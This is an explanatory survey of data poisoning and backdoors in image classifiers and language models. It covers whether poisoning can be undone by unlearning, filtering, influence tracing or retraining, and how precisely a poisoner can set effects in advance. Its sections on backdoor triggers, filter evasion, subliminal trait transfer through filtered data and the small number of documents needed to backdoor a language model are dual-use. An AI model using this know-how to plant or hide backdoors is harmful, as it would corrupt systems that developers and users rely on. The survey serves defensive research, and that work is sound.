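# Reversibility and calibration of data poisoning: can its effects be removed from a trained model, or set in advance?

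## What undoing and calibrating data poisoning mean

Data poisoning means corrupting a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model does. The poisoner adds examples or alters existing ones, and these take effect when the developer trains the model on them. Developers gather much of their data from web pages and outside contributors and cannot inspect all of it, so a poisoner needs no access to the model. The same damage can arise without an attacker, for instance when annotators misread their instructions.

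A developer who discovers that a finished model has learned from poisoned data will want to know whether the effect can be removed without completely retraining the model. The seriousness of the threat also depends on how precisely a poisoner can choose the effect in advance. Answering these questions requires defining "removed" and "precisely", and it helps to know first what training does with an example.

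### From examples to weights

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the network a small batch of examples, measures how far its answers fall from the given labels (the loss), and works out in which direction each weight would have to move to reduce that loss (the gradient). It moves every weight a little that way and takes the next batch, usually passing through the whole dataset many times. In the simplest version, the rule for one step is

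new weights = old weights − learning rate × sum of the batch's gradients.

A training example's effect is hard to remove because its gradient depends on the weights when the example is used, and those weights depend on every earlier batch. An image in the first batch therefore changes the update that each later image produces. Training ends with a single set of weights and no record of what each image contributed, so nobody can look up one image's contribution and subtract it.

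This results from how networks learn, and it does not apply to some other kinds of model. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, built image classifiers in which fixed, hand-designed filters turn each picture into 1,024 numbers and an exact formula then fits the labels. The formula uses the data only through two sums, so deleting a picture means subtracting its terms and solving again. In 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched full retraining up to rounding error. However, the classifiers reached only 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, while an ordinary network in the same study reached 92.7%.

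Training examples also differ greatly in how much they affect a model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat photograph labelled "chair". A network can learn to call that picture a chair, but no network trained without it would. The standard memorisation score is the probability that models trained with an example give its label, minus the probability that models trained without it do. For an ordinary cat labelled "cat", the score is near zero, because models can learn the label from thousands of other cat photographs. Large networks can memorise many unusual examples without getting noticeably worse at anything else, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the reasons poisoning works on them.

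### Kinds of poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower accuracy overall, for example by using corrupted pictures to make an image classifier err on all kinds of images. Targeted poisoning aims to change the output for particular inputs, so that a classifier works normally except that it labels one chosen photograph of a bird as a dog. A backdoor is a planted behaviour (the payload) that appears only when a certain feature (the trigger) is present in the input. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a model that judges film reviews correctly unless a review contains a word such as "Disney", in which case it gives the verdict the poisoner wanted.

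Mislabelling between two classes is cruder. If the labels of many cats and dogs are swapped, the trained model confuses the two animals. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) includes this case because it can happen without malice, for example when the guidelines for annotators are ambiguous. The damage affects every cat and dog, whereas a backdoor affects only inputs with a special mark, and this difference matters for repair.

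Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate. They add the trigger to test pictures the model has not seen and calculate the share on which it shows the behaviour the poisoner wanted. A clean model also scores above zero, because it sometimes gives the poisoner's label by mistake. When poisoning targets one photograph, a single trained model yields only a hit or a miss. For indiscriminate poisoning, the natural measure is the loss of accuracy.

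### 500 images in 50,000

A simple experiment by Goel and colleagues serves as a running example. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and, in 500 of them (1%), turned a few pixels in the bottom right corner white and changed the label to "airplane", the first class on the list. These 500 images are the poison set. A network trained on all 50,000 images learns to recognise frogs, but it also learns to label a frog with those white pixels as an airplane.

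A developer's options depend on how much of the poison set they know about. In the best case, they can identify all 500 poisoned images. More often, someone has checked a sample of the data and found only part of the poison set, say 50 images. The identified fraction, α, is then 50/500 = 0.1. Goel and colleagues assume that the images found are a random sample of the poison set, which is reasonable if they come from a random audit but much less so if they come from a tip about one website. The other 450 poisoned images are still in the data that the developer believes to be clean, so even retraining on that data can fail.

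A developer may instead know the trigger but none of the poisoned examples, perhaps because a user has reported what happens to pictures with white corners. Knowing the trigger is useful because the developer can make new pictures with the mark, label them correctly and train the model on them. But the developer may still not know everything about the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports a search of backdoored image classifiers for substitute patterns that set off the same payload. After the models were trained against those patterns, attack success rates were still above 95% on CIFAR-10 for three of four types of backdoor.

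Finally, the developer may know only that something is wrong and have a modest amount of trustworthy data. The developer may still be able to undo some of the damage. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), training a language model to drop one backdoor also weakened some others, though not all.

### Three standards of reversal

Under the strictest standard, the repaired model must match the retrained baseline, a model trained from scratch without the poison set. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had not been in its training data. Exact unlearning retrains every part of the model that those examples affected. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights and aims to get close to the same result with less computation.

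"Match" needs care, because retraining does not give the same model twice. Different random seeds mean different starting weights and a different order of examples, and so slightly different results. The formal definition, which Triantafillou and colleagues review, therefore compares probabilities. For every set R of possible models it requires that

Pr[retraining gives a model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearning gives a model in R] + δ,

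and the same again with the two procedures exchanged. With ε and δ both zero the procedures are statistically identical, and larger values allow more difference. The definition does not ask the model to fail on the deleted pictures. A network that never saw the 500 poisoned images will still recognise most of the frogs among them, thanks to all the other frogs.

The choice of baseline matters. Suppose a developer finds 50 of 500 poisoned images and makes the model perfectly match one retrained without those 50. The model will still behave as if it had learned from the other 450. Triantafillou and colleagues call removing the effect of the identified examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour those examples represent. Undoing poisoning requires unlearning, so the baseline must be a model trained without any of the 500.

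A developer could also ask only for corrected behaviour, without reference to weights or baselines. Goel and colleagues define this with two accuracies. The first is accuracy on the affected inputs, which here means that the model classifies frogs with white corners as frogs again. The second is accuracy on all other inputs, which the repair should not reduce.

Researchers disagree about which of these standards to pursue. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue for judging outputs alone. They flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers, changing the weights as a whole by at most 2%, and accuracy fell by between 12 and 82 points. Closeness in the weights therefore guarantees little about behaviour. They also object that a retrained model can itself misbehave. For example, an image generator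 trained only on openly licensed pictures still drew SpongeBob. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) instead argues for reserving the term for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of examples, though changing behaviour may be useful for other purposes.

The strength of the SpongeBob objection seems to depend on the kind of poison. A model trained without the 500 images is a good standard for the airplane backdoor, because nothing in clean data connects white corners with airplanes. It is a weaker standard for confusion between cats and dogs, because a clean model will sometimes confuse them too. The point about weights is stronger, but it applies to loose approximations of the baseline rather than to the baseline itself.

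A model can also differ from the baseline without doing any harm. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* added faint random noise to 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, left the labels alone, and kept a record of the noise. The trained network classified test images about as well as before. But its gradients with respect to the original images correlated with the recorded noise, which would not happen in a network trained without it, so anyone with the record could tell the two networks apart. Such a model needs repair under the matching standard but not under the behavioural one. The trace matters if the purpose is to prove that somebody's data are gone, but hardly matters if the purpose is a working classifier.

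The opposite case is more troubling, because a backdoor that seems to be gone can return quickly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a small patch and assumed that the developer had found a tenth of the poisoned images. They compared the network's internal activity on those images with its activity on clean ones, and edited the last layer to delete the directions in which the two differed most. The attack success rate dropped from about 95% to 1.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean pictures, so by the behavioural test the backdoor was gone. They then trained the network for one more step, on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images, and the rate went back up to 97%. A network that had never had the backdoor stayed at 1–2% after the same step.

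A third standard therefore requires that the behaviour is corrected and does not come back. A behaviour has been removed if it is no easier to restore than to teach to a model that never had it. If it no longer shows but returns easily, it has only been suppressed. The comparison with a clean model is necessary because any network will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned data.

Trying to bring the behaviour back is one way to tell whether it was removed or only suppressed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that measuring outputs alone, however thoroughly, cannot distinguish the two. For any repaired model, one can construct another that gives the same output on every input but whose hidden layer also contains all the features of the original poisoned model, connected to the output by weights of zero.

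The last-layer edit is one of several removal methods that have failed. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, had already found that models repaired by the leading methods of the time regained their backdoors after brief training on a few poisoned samples. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested twelve unlearning methods on image classifiers and in most cases could restore most of the supposedly deleted information from the inner layers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes forgotten content returning even after fine-tuning on harmless data.

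A repair can still last without a full retraining. When Min and colleagues repaired models using the true trigger and correct labels, the average attack success rate on one standard network was 1.3% after the repair and only 2.2% after an attempt to revive the backdoor. This result doesn't show that the repaired weights matched a retrained baseline. A model that matches the baseline will resist revival as well as the baseline does, but other models may resist it too.

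### Dose, target and scope

Calibrating poison means setting its effect in advance, and the poisoner would have to control three things: dose, target and scope. Dose is the amount of poison, such as 50, 500 or 5,000 images. Target is the intended behaviour, which in the example is labelling marked pictures as airplanes. A model that labelled marked frogs as ships would be wrong, but not in the way the poisoner intended. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) likewise counts an error as a success only if the model gives the chosen label. Scope is whatever else changes, such as accuracy on unmarked pictures. A poisoner may hit the target and still misjudge the scope, for instance by making the classifier so inaccurate on ordinary images that the developer discards it.

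Control can also mean control of the average or control of one particular model, and the two are easy to mix up. Suppose that a targeted attack on a single photograph works in exactly half of all training runs. A poisoner who knows this has a perfect estimate of the average, and for the one run that the developer will actually carry out has a coin toss. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give the general form. For any forecast of what a model trained on given data will do,

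expected squared error = (forecast − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between runs.

Better forecasting can shrink the first term to zero but doesn't change the second, which comes from the randomness of training. In the coin-toss case, with a hit scored as 1 and a miss as 0, the second term is 0.25, the largest value possible for an outcome scored 0 or 1.

Early experiments showed that this variance can be large. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), repeated runs gave very different error rates even with the same share of flipped labels, starting weights and batch size. Results can also vary by target. In *MetaPoison* (2020), which tested 20 airplane photographs with 20 training runs for each, success depended heavily on which photograph the attacker had chosen. Researchers responded by averaging their results. The success rates in *Witches'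 Brew* (2020) are means over repeated training runs and then over ten randomly drawn attacks. Such averages allow a fair comparison of methods, but their error margins show how precisely the average is known and don't predict the outcome of a single attack. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), one attack has a success rate of 46.3%, give or take 6.8 points, but each individual attempt either succeeded or failed.

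Since then it has become possible to forecast a single training run, provided the starting weights and the order of the data are fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom fix both, which removes the variance between runs, and then trace the influence of each example backwards through the whole of training. When they removed random 1% portions of the CIFAR-10 training set, their predicted losses correlated with the true ones at 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. Each prediction needs a separate backward pass through the full training run, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce this computation. Ilyas and Engstrom's tests removed ordinary examples at random, which is a milder change than adding examples designed to mislead. The method also favours the developer, because someone who slips pictures into a public dataset normally controls neither the starting weights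 nor the order of the data.

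## Finding the poisoned examples by filtering and tracing

Most ways of removing poison begin with a list of the poisoned examples. A developer can compile one by screening the dataset for suspicious examples, usually before training but sometimes with the help of a model already trained on it. The developer can also trace a bad output of the finished model, such as the label "airplane" on a marked image of a frog, back to the training examples behind it. Screening can be done before anyone knows of a problem, while tracing requires a bad output to start from, which narrows the search.

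### Screening and the recall problem

Some filters flag outliers, examples that lie far from the rest of their class by some measure of distance. Others flag patterns that suspiciously many examples share, such as one phrase attached to a hundred unrelated photographs. If a developer has a record of where each example came from, known as its provenance, they can also drop everything from an untrustworthy contributor without judging the examples one by one.

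A filter's recall is the share of the poisoned examples that it catches. If a poisoner places 5,000 documents in a corpus and a filter catches 95% of them, 250 remain, which may be enough to create a backdoor in a language model. Whether the attack still works therefore depends on how many poisoned documents remain, not on the percentage caught.

Filters also discard clean data. If this one wrongly removes 5% of the clean documents, it discards about 500,000 of them to catch 4,750 poisoned ones. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, is below 1%. A developer who only wants a safe corpus may accept that loss, but the flagged documents are nearly useless for working out what the attack was.

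The simplest filters rely on poisoned examples looking unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters on linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and choose a class by the sign of the total. Each filter discarded the most extreme 5% of every class. Two measured an example's distance from the centre of its class, and the others measured its distance from its nearest neighbours, how badly a model fitted it, and how far it strayed from the main directions of variation in the data. Existing attacks all failed. But new attacks designed to evade the filters raised the error of a spam detector from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%, by adding only 3% poisoned data.

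These attacks worked because the poisoned points were coordinated. A point with several near-copies has close neighbours, so a nearest-neighbour filter does not flag it. The model also fits a cluster more closely, which lowers the loss of each point in it. Clustering works less well against filters based on class centres, because 3% of the data cannot move a centre far. For those filters, the researchers searched only among points that the filter would accept. They also proved that, for common two-class linear models and a fixed, convex region of acceptable points, two distinct points can reproduce the effect of any larger poison set, so clustering need not weaken the attack. However, their attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which is more than most attackers would know.

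Every filter relies on an assumption about how poison differs from clean data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else, although every altered picture was a plausible picture of a cat in a hat. Triggers can also arise without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Without further assumptions, a trigger can't be distinguished from other features of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature, meaning the one for which adding a training example that contains it changes the model's output most. They argue that if a natural feature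 were stronger, an attacker could use that one instead.

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) start from the related idea that a small set of poisoned examples can redirect a model only if they all push it the same way during training. The examples should therefore have something in common that the attacker cannot hide without weakening the attack. Their filter, also called TraceGuard, screens image-caption pairs before training. It uses existing encoders to turn each image and each caption into a list of numbers, then computes six features of every pair. One measures whether similar images have similar captions. Another measures how often a phrase from the caption recurs in the corpus, and a third measures whether deleting a phrase would make the caption fit better with those of similar images. TraceGuard flags pairs that rank near the top on several features and sets its own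 cut-off, so the developer doesn't need to know how much poison there is.

Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. The competing filter with the highest recall removed 46.9% of the poisoned pairs and 23.0% of the clean ones. After training on the data filtered by TraceGuard, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 set-ups.

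The exceptions show the recall problem. TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the small remainder was enough to sustain the attack, whose success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of the same attack, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison brought the rate down to 1.6%.

Li and colleagues also report that TraceGuard missed the poison for one backdoor at all four tested poisoning rates below 5%. Attackers who knew how the filter worked could evade it, though this sometimes weakened the attack. In one case they cut recall to 1%, but their changes lowered the attack's success rate without filtering from 87% to 8%. In another they cut recall to 13%, and the success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. TraceGuard also removed 5–10% of the data in corpora that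 contained no poison, and 20% in one that mixed several sources, so a flagged example is weak evidence of an attack.

### Tracing a bad output with influence functions

Tracing means finding the training examples that made the model more likely to give the bad output. The direct method is to retrain the model once for each example, leaving that example out, but this takes far too much computation. An influence function instead estimates each example's effect from the finished model. Its formula follows from the assumption that training stopped at a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the average loss.

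Call the trained weights θ* and the average training loss L. Now give one training example z slightly more weight, by an amount ε, and let training settle again at new weights θ′. At the new lowest point the gradients must again cancel:

∇L(θ′) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ′) = 0,

where ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on z and ∇ stands for the gradient. For a tiny ε the weights hardly move. The gradient of L was zero at θ*, so at θ′ it is roughly H(θ′ − θ*), where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Putting this into the equation and solving it gives

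θ′ − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

To see what this does to the bad output, treat that output as a test example t, made up of the marked frog and the label "airplane" that the model gave it. The loss on t changes by its own gradient multiplied by the change in the weights. The influence of z on t is the resulting fall in loss per unit of added weight:

influence(z, t) = ∇ℓ(t, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

A large positive score means that z supports the answer "airplane" for this frog. (Some papers use the opposite sign.) The formula compares the direction in which z pulls the weights with the direction that would make the bad output more likely, adjusting for how easily the weights move in each direction. A network with 10 million weights has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC.

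Ranking the training examples by this score alone works poorly for finding poison. One test used EK-FAC on CIFAR-10 against a clean-label attack of the *Witches' Brew* type, which alters images faintly but leaves their labels correct. The resulting list contained only 17.4% of the poisoned images, and fewer than 1 in 100 images on it were poisoned. This is partly because ordinary airplane pictures also support the answer "airplane".

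Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence* (published in a journal in 2026 as *Delta-Influence*), therefore looked at how the scores change when the test example changes. Their method starts from a single affected test image, replaces the model's wrong label with a random one, and blurs, rotates or recolours the image. It then recalculates each training example's influence and subtracts the original score. The score drops consistently for poisoned images, because they supported a specific link between image and label that the alteration breaks, while for clean images it usually changes little and shows no clear trend. A single comparison would still flag many clean images by chance, so the method repeats it with different alterations and flags an example only if its score falls sharply in nearly all of them.

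Both alterations are needed. On CIFAR-10 with a faint trigger spread over the whole image, changing only the label found all the poisoned examples, but at 6.3% precision. Changing only the image raised precision to 28.9% but found just 26.4% of the poisoned examples. Changing both found all of them at 13.3% precision.

The main experiments tested three kinds of poison: a visible patch, the faint whole-image trigger and the *Witches' Brew* attack. The researchers planted each in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and compared Delta-Influence with five other detection methods. Two of these look for unusual groups in the network's internal activity, one looks for frequencies in the images that suggest poisoning, and two are standard influence estimates. The researchers then retrained the network without the images each method had flagged, and counted the poison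 as removed if the attack success rate was below 5%. Delta-Influence removed the poison in all six combinations of poison and dataset with little loss of accuracy, while the next-best methods removed it in three. It also removed all three poisons from Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs.

Delta-Influence's lists still contained mostly clean images in these six cases, with precision between 2.1% and 37.3%, but they were much shorter than some of the other methods' lists. For the faint trigger on CIFAR-10, one of the methods based on internal activity caught 99.1% of the poison but flagged what works out to nearly half of the training set, while Delta-Influence flagged roughly 3,800 of the 50,000 images.

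A level of recall that is enough to stop one attack can be useless against another. In the *Witches' Brew* test, Delta-Influence found only 19.4% of the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, yet retraining without the images on its list ended the attack. Removing the other 80.6% of the poison instead left the attack succeeding every time. Evidently, a small fraction of the poisoned images caused nearly all of the effect. The comparison is slightly uneven because the list also contained about 2,800 clean images and the alternative contained none, but the gap between 0% and 100% success is hard to explain that way. Curing the faint trigger, by contrast, required finding nearly all of the poison.

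Delta-Influence needs at least one affected test example, so it cannot help with a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. A known poisoned training image is not a reliable substitute. When Li and colleagues started from such an image in the *Witches' Brew* case, the resulting list was useful on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. Using more affected test examples does help. For the patch on Imagenette, precision rose from 49% with one affected test image to 67% with five.

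In language models, a single bad output is a less obvious place to start, because the highest-scoring training examples often share its wording rather than its meaning. A developer may also care about a general tendency, such as giving harmful advice, that no single answer captures. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the loss on one output with the strength of a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the tendency. They fine-tuned models on datasets in which half of the examples contained flaws such as insecure code or bad medical advice. When they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, an automated judge rated the resulting models markedly less "evil". Harmful examples are easier to find when they make up half of the data than when they make up 1%. Computing time is another obstacle. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds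 with ordinary influence functions and 57 seconds with the simplest approximation. If the time grows in proportion to the number of examples, scoring a million would take about 13 days with ordinary influence functions, or 16 hours with the approximation.

An adversary may also interfere with the tracing. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, changed influence scores as they wished by slightly altering the model. Their models were simple logistic regressions, and the attack requires access to the weights, which someone who only supplies training data does not have.

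### When no single example looks poisoned

Screening examples one by one relies on the poison being visible in them. Cloud and colleagues cast doubt on this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. They instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before this training.

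*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) helps explain this with a simple geometrical argument. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's starting weights plus a small change d, which represents the love of cats. Training on the teacher's numbers moves the student by some step s. If s and d point partly the same way (sᵀd > 0), a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher, and so towards the love of cats, whatever the training data are about.

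The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly in two small open models. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. With the add-on size that worked best, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only when the instructions at the top of the conversation were the same in training and testing. With no instructions in the test, the same model scored 12.9%. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later produced it in a much smaller model while training all the weights, so LoRA is not strictly necessary.

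Researchers have also disagreed about how closely related the teacher and student must be. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two must share their starting weights. Tang and colleagues found exceptions, but the effect was much weaker in those cases. When teacher and student came from the same small model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points, although one student gained 61 points. So for number sequences, the practical danger is greatest when the poisoner can use the same model that the developer will train.

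The trait may also be easier to detect than individual examples suggest. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) uses the whole dataset to infer the teacher's instruction. In theory, the instruction that produced the data makes them more probable than any other instruction would. The method first finds a string of adjustable numbers that helps the model predict the data when used in place of an instruction. It then asks the model to put that string into words and keeps the sentences that predict the data best. The recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The method worked even on datasets that failed to change the student. The dataset as a whole therefore contained enough information to identify the trait, although nobody could have read it off a single list of numbers. All of these datasets were built to carry a hidden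 trait, so it remains unclear how well the method would work as a routine check on ordinary data.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from random numbers, which are unlikely to appear in a training set, to ordinary text. The researchers instructed a teacher model to feel warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns connected with the target, or in which a language model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. Student models trained on it still named the target as a favourite far more often, even when they and the teacher belonged to different model families.

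Draganov and colleagues then tried eleven data-level defences, including a control that removed a random tenth of the data. Filters based on word frequencies and on a language model's judgement caught at most 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. The judge caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, so the filter itself was not at fault. Having another model rewrite every answer helped somewhat more. GPT-4.1 named Reagan 60% of the time after rewriting, compared with 80% after random removal, and named Stalin 8% of the time, compared with 33%. A classifier trained on labelled poison for the same four targets stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three.

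These results come from conditions that favour the poisoner. Unless stated otherwise, every example in the dataset came from the biased teacher. Four of the eleven defences look for a poisoned minority that differs from a clean majority, which these datasets did not have. In mixed datasets, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. For example, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The effect was also stronger for open-ended requests, which give the teacher more freedom, and it varied unpredictably between targets. The researchers did not test whether human readers could spot a pattern.

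An influence score does not depend on how an example looks, so tracing might still apply to this kind of poison. But if thousands of examples each contribute a little, tracing may not yield a short list of responsible examples. Tracking the data's provenance looks more promising. If a poisoner must supply a large share of a fine-tuning set from one teacher, a developer who knows which data came from that teacher can discard all of it without deciding which answers are poisoned.

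## Retraining without the poisoned data

A developer who has a list of the poisoned examples can delete them and train a new model from random weights. This repair always meets the standard of the retrained baseline, because the new model is itself such a baseline. The poisoned examples never affected its weights, so a backdoor is no easier to revive in it than in any other clean model.

The argument for retraining rests on four assumptions, each of which can be false: the developer has found all the poison, nothing else that goes into the new model came from the old one, the same poison will not return the next time the developer collects data, and the developer can afford another training run.

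### Poison that survives retraining

If the list is incomplete, the new model learns from whatever poison the developer missed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model hardly grows with the amount of training data, so a few missed documents may be enough. Discarding clean data along with the poison rarely matters, so a developer who suspects one website can discard all of its pages. Delta-Influence's lists included many clean images, and discarding them lowered accuracy only slightly.

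Deleting the poisoned examples does not affect anything that the poisoned model helped to produce. Developers use existing models to write synthetic training text, to label data and to build reward models, which score answers during post-training. They also distil large models by training smaller ones to imitate their outputs. Suppose a developer used the airplane classifier to label a million new photographs. Those with white pixels in the corner would be labelled "airplane", and a new model trained on them could learn the backdoor even without the original 500 images.

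A backdoor passes less easily into synthetic text, because the prompts used to generate the text will rarely contain the trigger. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) tested common poisoning and backdoor attacks and found that the poisoned models rarely reproduced the poison in their synthetic samples. It also developed modified attacks that do spread through synthetic data. A general tendency needs no trigger, and subliminal learning experiments showed that it can pass through filtered data. The safest course is to discard everything the poisoned model produced, but that requires a record of which model produced what.

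New data can also bring the poison back. A developer who retrains months later will usually want fresh web pages, and the pages that carried the poison may still be online, perhaps with copies on other sites. Retraining on the old collection minus the poison avoids this, but the new model starts out of date.

### What a retraining run costs

For the largest companies, money is less of an obstacle to retraining than one might expect, because retraining repeats only the final training run and not the experiments that led up to it, which cost more. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of the models it released. At two smaller Chinese companies, final runs took 23% of a $141 million budget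 (MiniMax) and 12% of a $216 million budget (Z.ai).

The most expensive single training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. By comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

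Time may be harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and will reach nine months around 2027. During a retraining run, the developer must withdraw the model or keep offering it with a known fault. Retraining also produces carbon emissions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent.

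A large company could retrain its model once after a serious attack, but could hardly do so every time someone finds a suspicious document. Many other organisations adapt a model that someone else trained, and they usually cannot retrain it because they have neither the original data nor the budget.

### Sharded training

Several methods aim for the same result as full retraining with less computation. The best known is SISA, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues designed in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) for people who want their personal data deleted. SISA splits the training data at random into parts called shards and trains a separate model on each. The models then vote on every answer. Each example is in only one shard, so deleting it means retraining only that shard's model. With 20 shards, one deletion takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining.

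SISA also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training data one at a time, and saves the weights before each addition. Retraining can then start just before the slice that contained the deleted example. For a single deletion, this reduces the computation needed to retrain the shard by at most a third on average, though by much more if the example is in a late slice.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It handled 8 deletions from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a dataset of house-number photos 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two points. On ImageNet, the method was only 1.36 times as fast with 39 deletions, and the share of images whose correct class was among the model's top five predictions fell by 19 points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced such accuracy losses.

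Poison sets are usually larger than this. If the developer has found all of the 500 poisoned images among 50,000, and they were spread at random over 20 shards, each shard contains about 25 of them. The chance that a particular shard has none is (1 − 1/20)^500, or about 7 in a trillion. The developer must therefore retrain all 20 models, which saves no work.

For K random deletions from N examples in S shards, the expected number of examples to retrain on is

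N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

With 20 shards, 5 deletions require about 23% of the work of a full retraining, 20 require 64% and 60 require 95%. This fits the experiments, in which sharding saved time only while the number of deletions was less than three times the number of shards. Bourtoule and colleagues did not intend the method for poisoning, because repairing a poisoned model doesn't require such a strict guarantee.

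Adding more shards does not solve the problem. With 500 shards, the developer would still expect to retrain 63% of the models, and each would have learned from only 100 images, or about ten per class. Even on simple tasks, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by more than five points. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, describes this trade-off as unsolved.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the guarantee behind sharding covers only deletions chosen without regard to the trained models. A developer who traces a bad output back to its training examples and deletes them breaks this condition, because the choice depends on a trained model. Assigning examples to each shard independently of the other shards restores a guarantee. The gap seems minor for undoing poison, because with or without the guarantee, none of the final models has trained on a deleted example.

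### Returning to a checkpoint

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If one dates from before the first poisoned example, the developer can load it and continue on clean data. The saving depends on how early that first example came. If m poisoned examples lie at random among T positions in a single pass through the data, the expected position of the first is

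(T + 1) / (m + 1).

If 250 poisoned documents are placed at random in the training data, the first one appears on average about 0.4% of the way through training, so a developer who retrains from that point has to repeat the other 99.6%. With a single poisoned document, the developer has to repeat half the run on average, and with 20 the share rises to 95%.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) derived this result and tested checkpoint recovery on Pythia, a family of open language models, further trained on Wikipedia text. A small model could restart from a checkpoint 59% of the way through training when the deleted examples were 1% of the data and all came late, but it had to start from the beginning when they were a random 5%. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, recovering from a random 5% deletion took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

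The recovered model had exactly the same weights as a model from a separate run in which the deleted examples contributed nothing to training. This required a log of the data order, random seeds and learning rates from the original training, and a single graphics processor set up to give exactly repeatable results. The method remains untested on many processors at once, which is how developers train large models. But undoing poison doesn't require an exact match, because continuing to train from a clean checkpoint on clean data always produces a model that has never learned from the poison.

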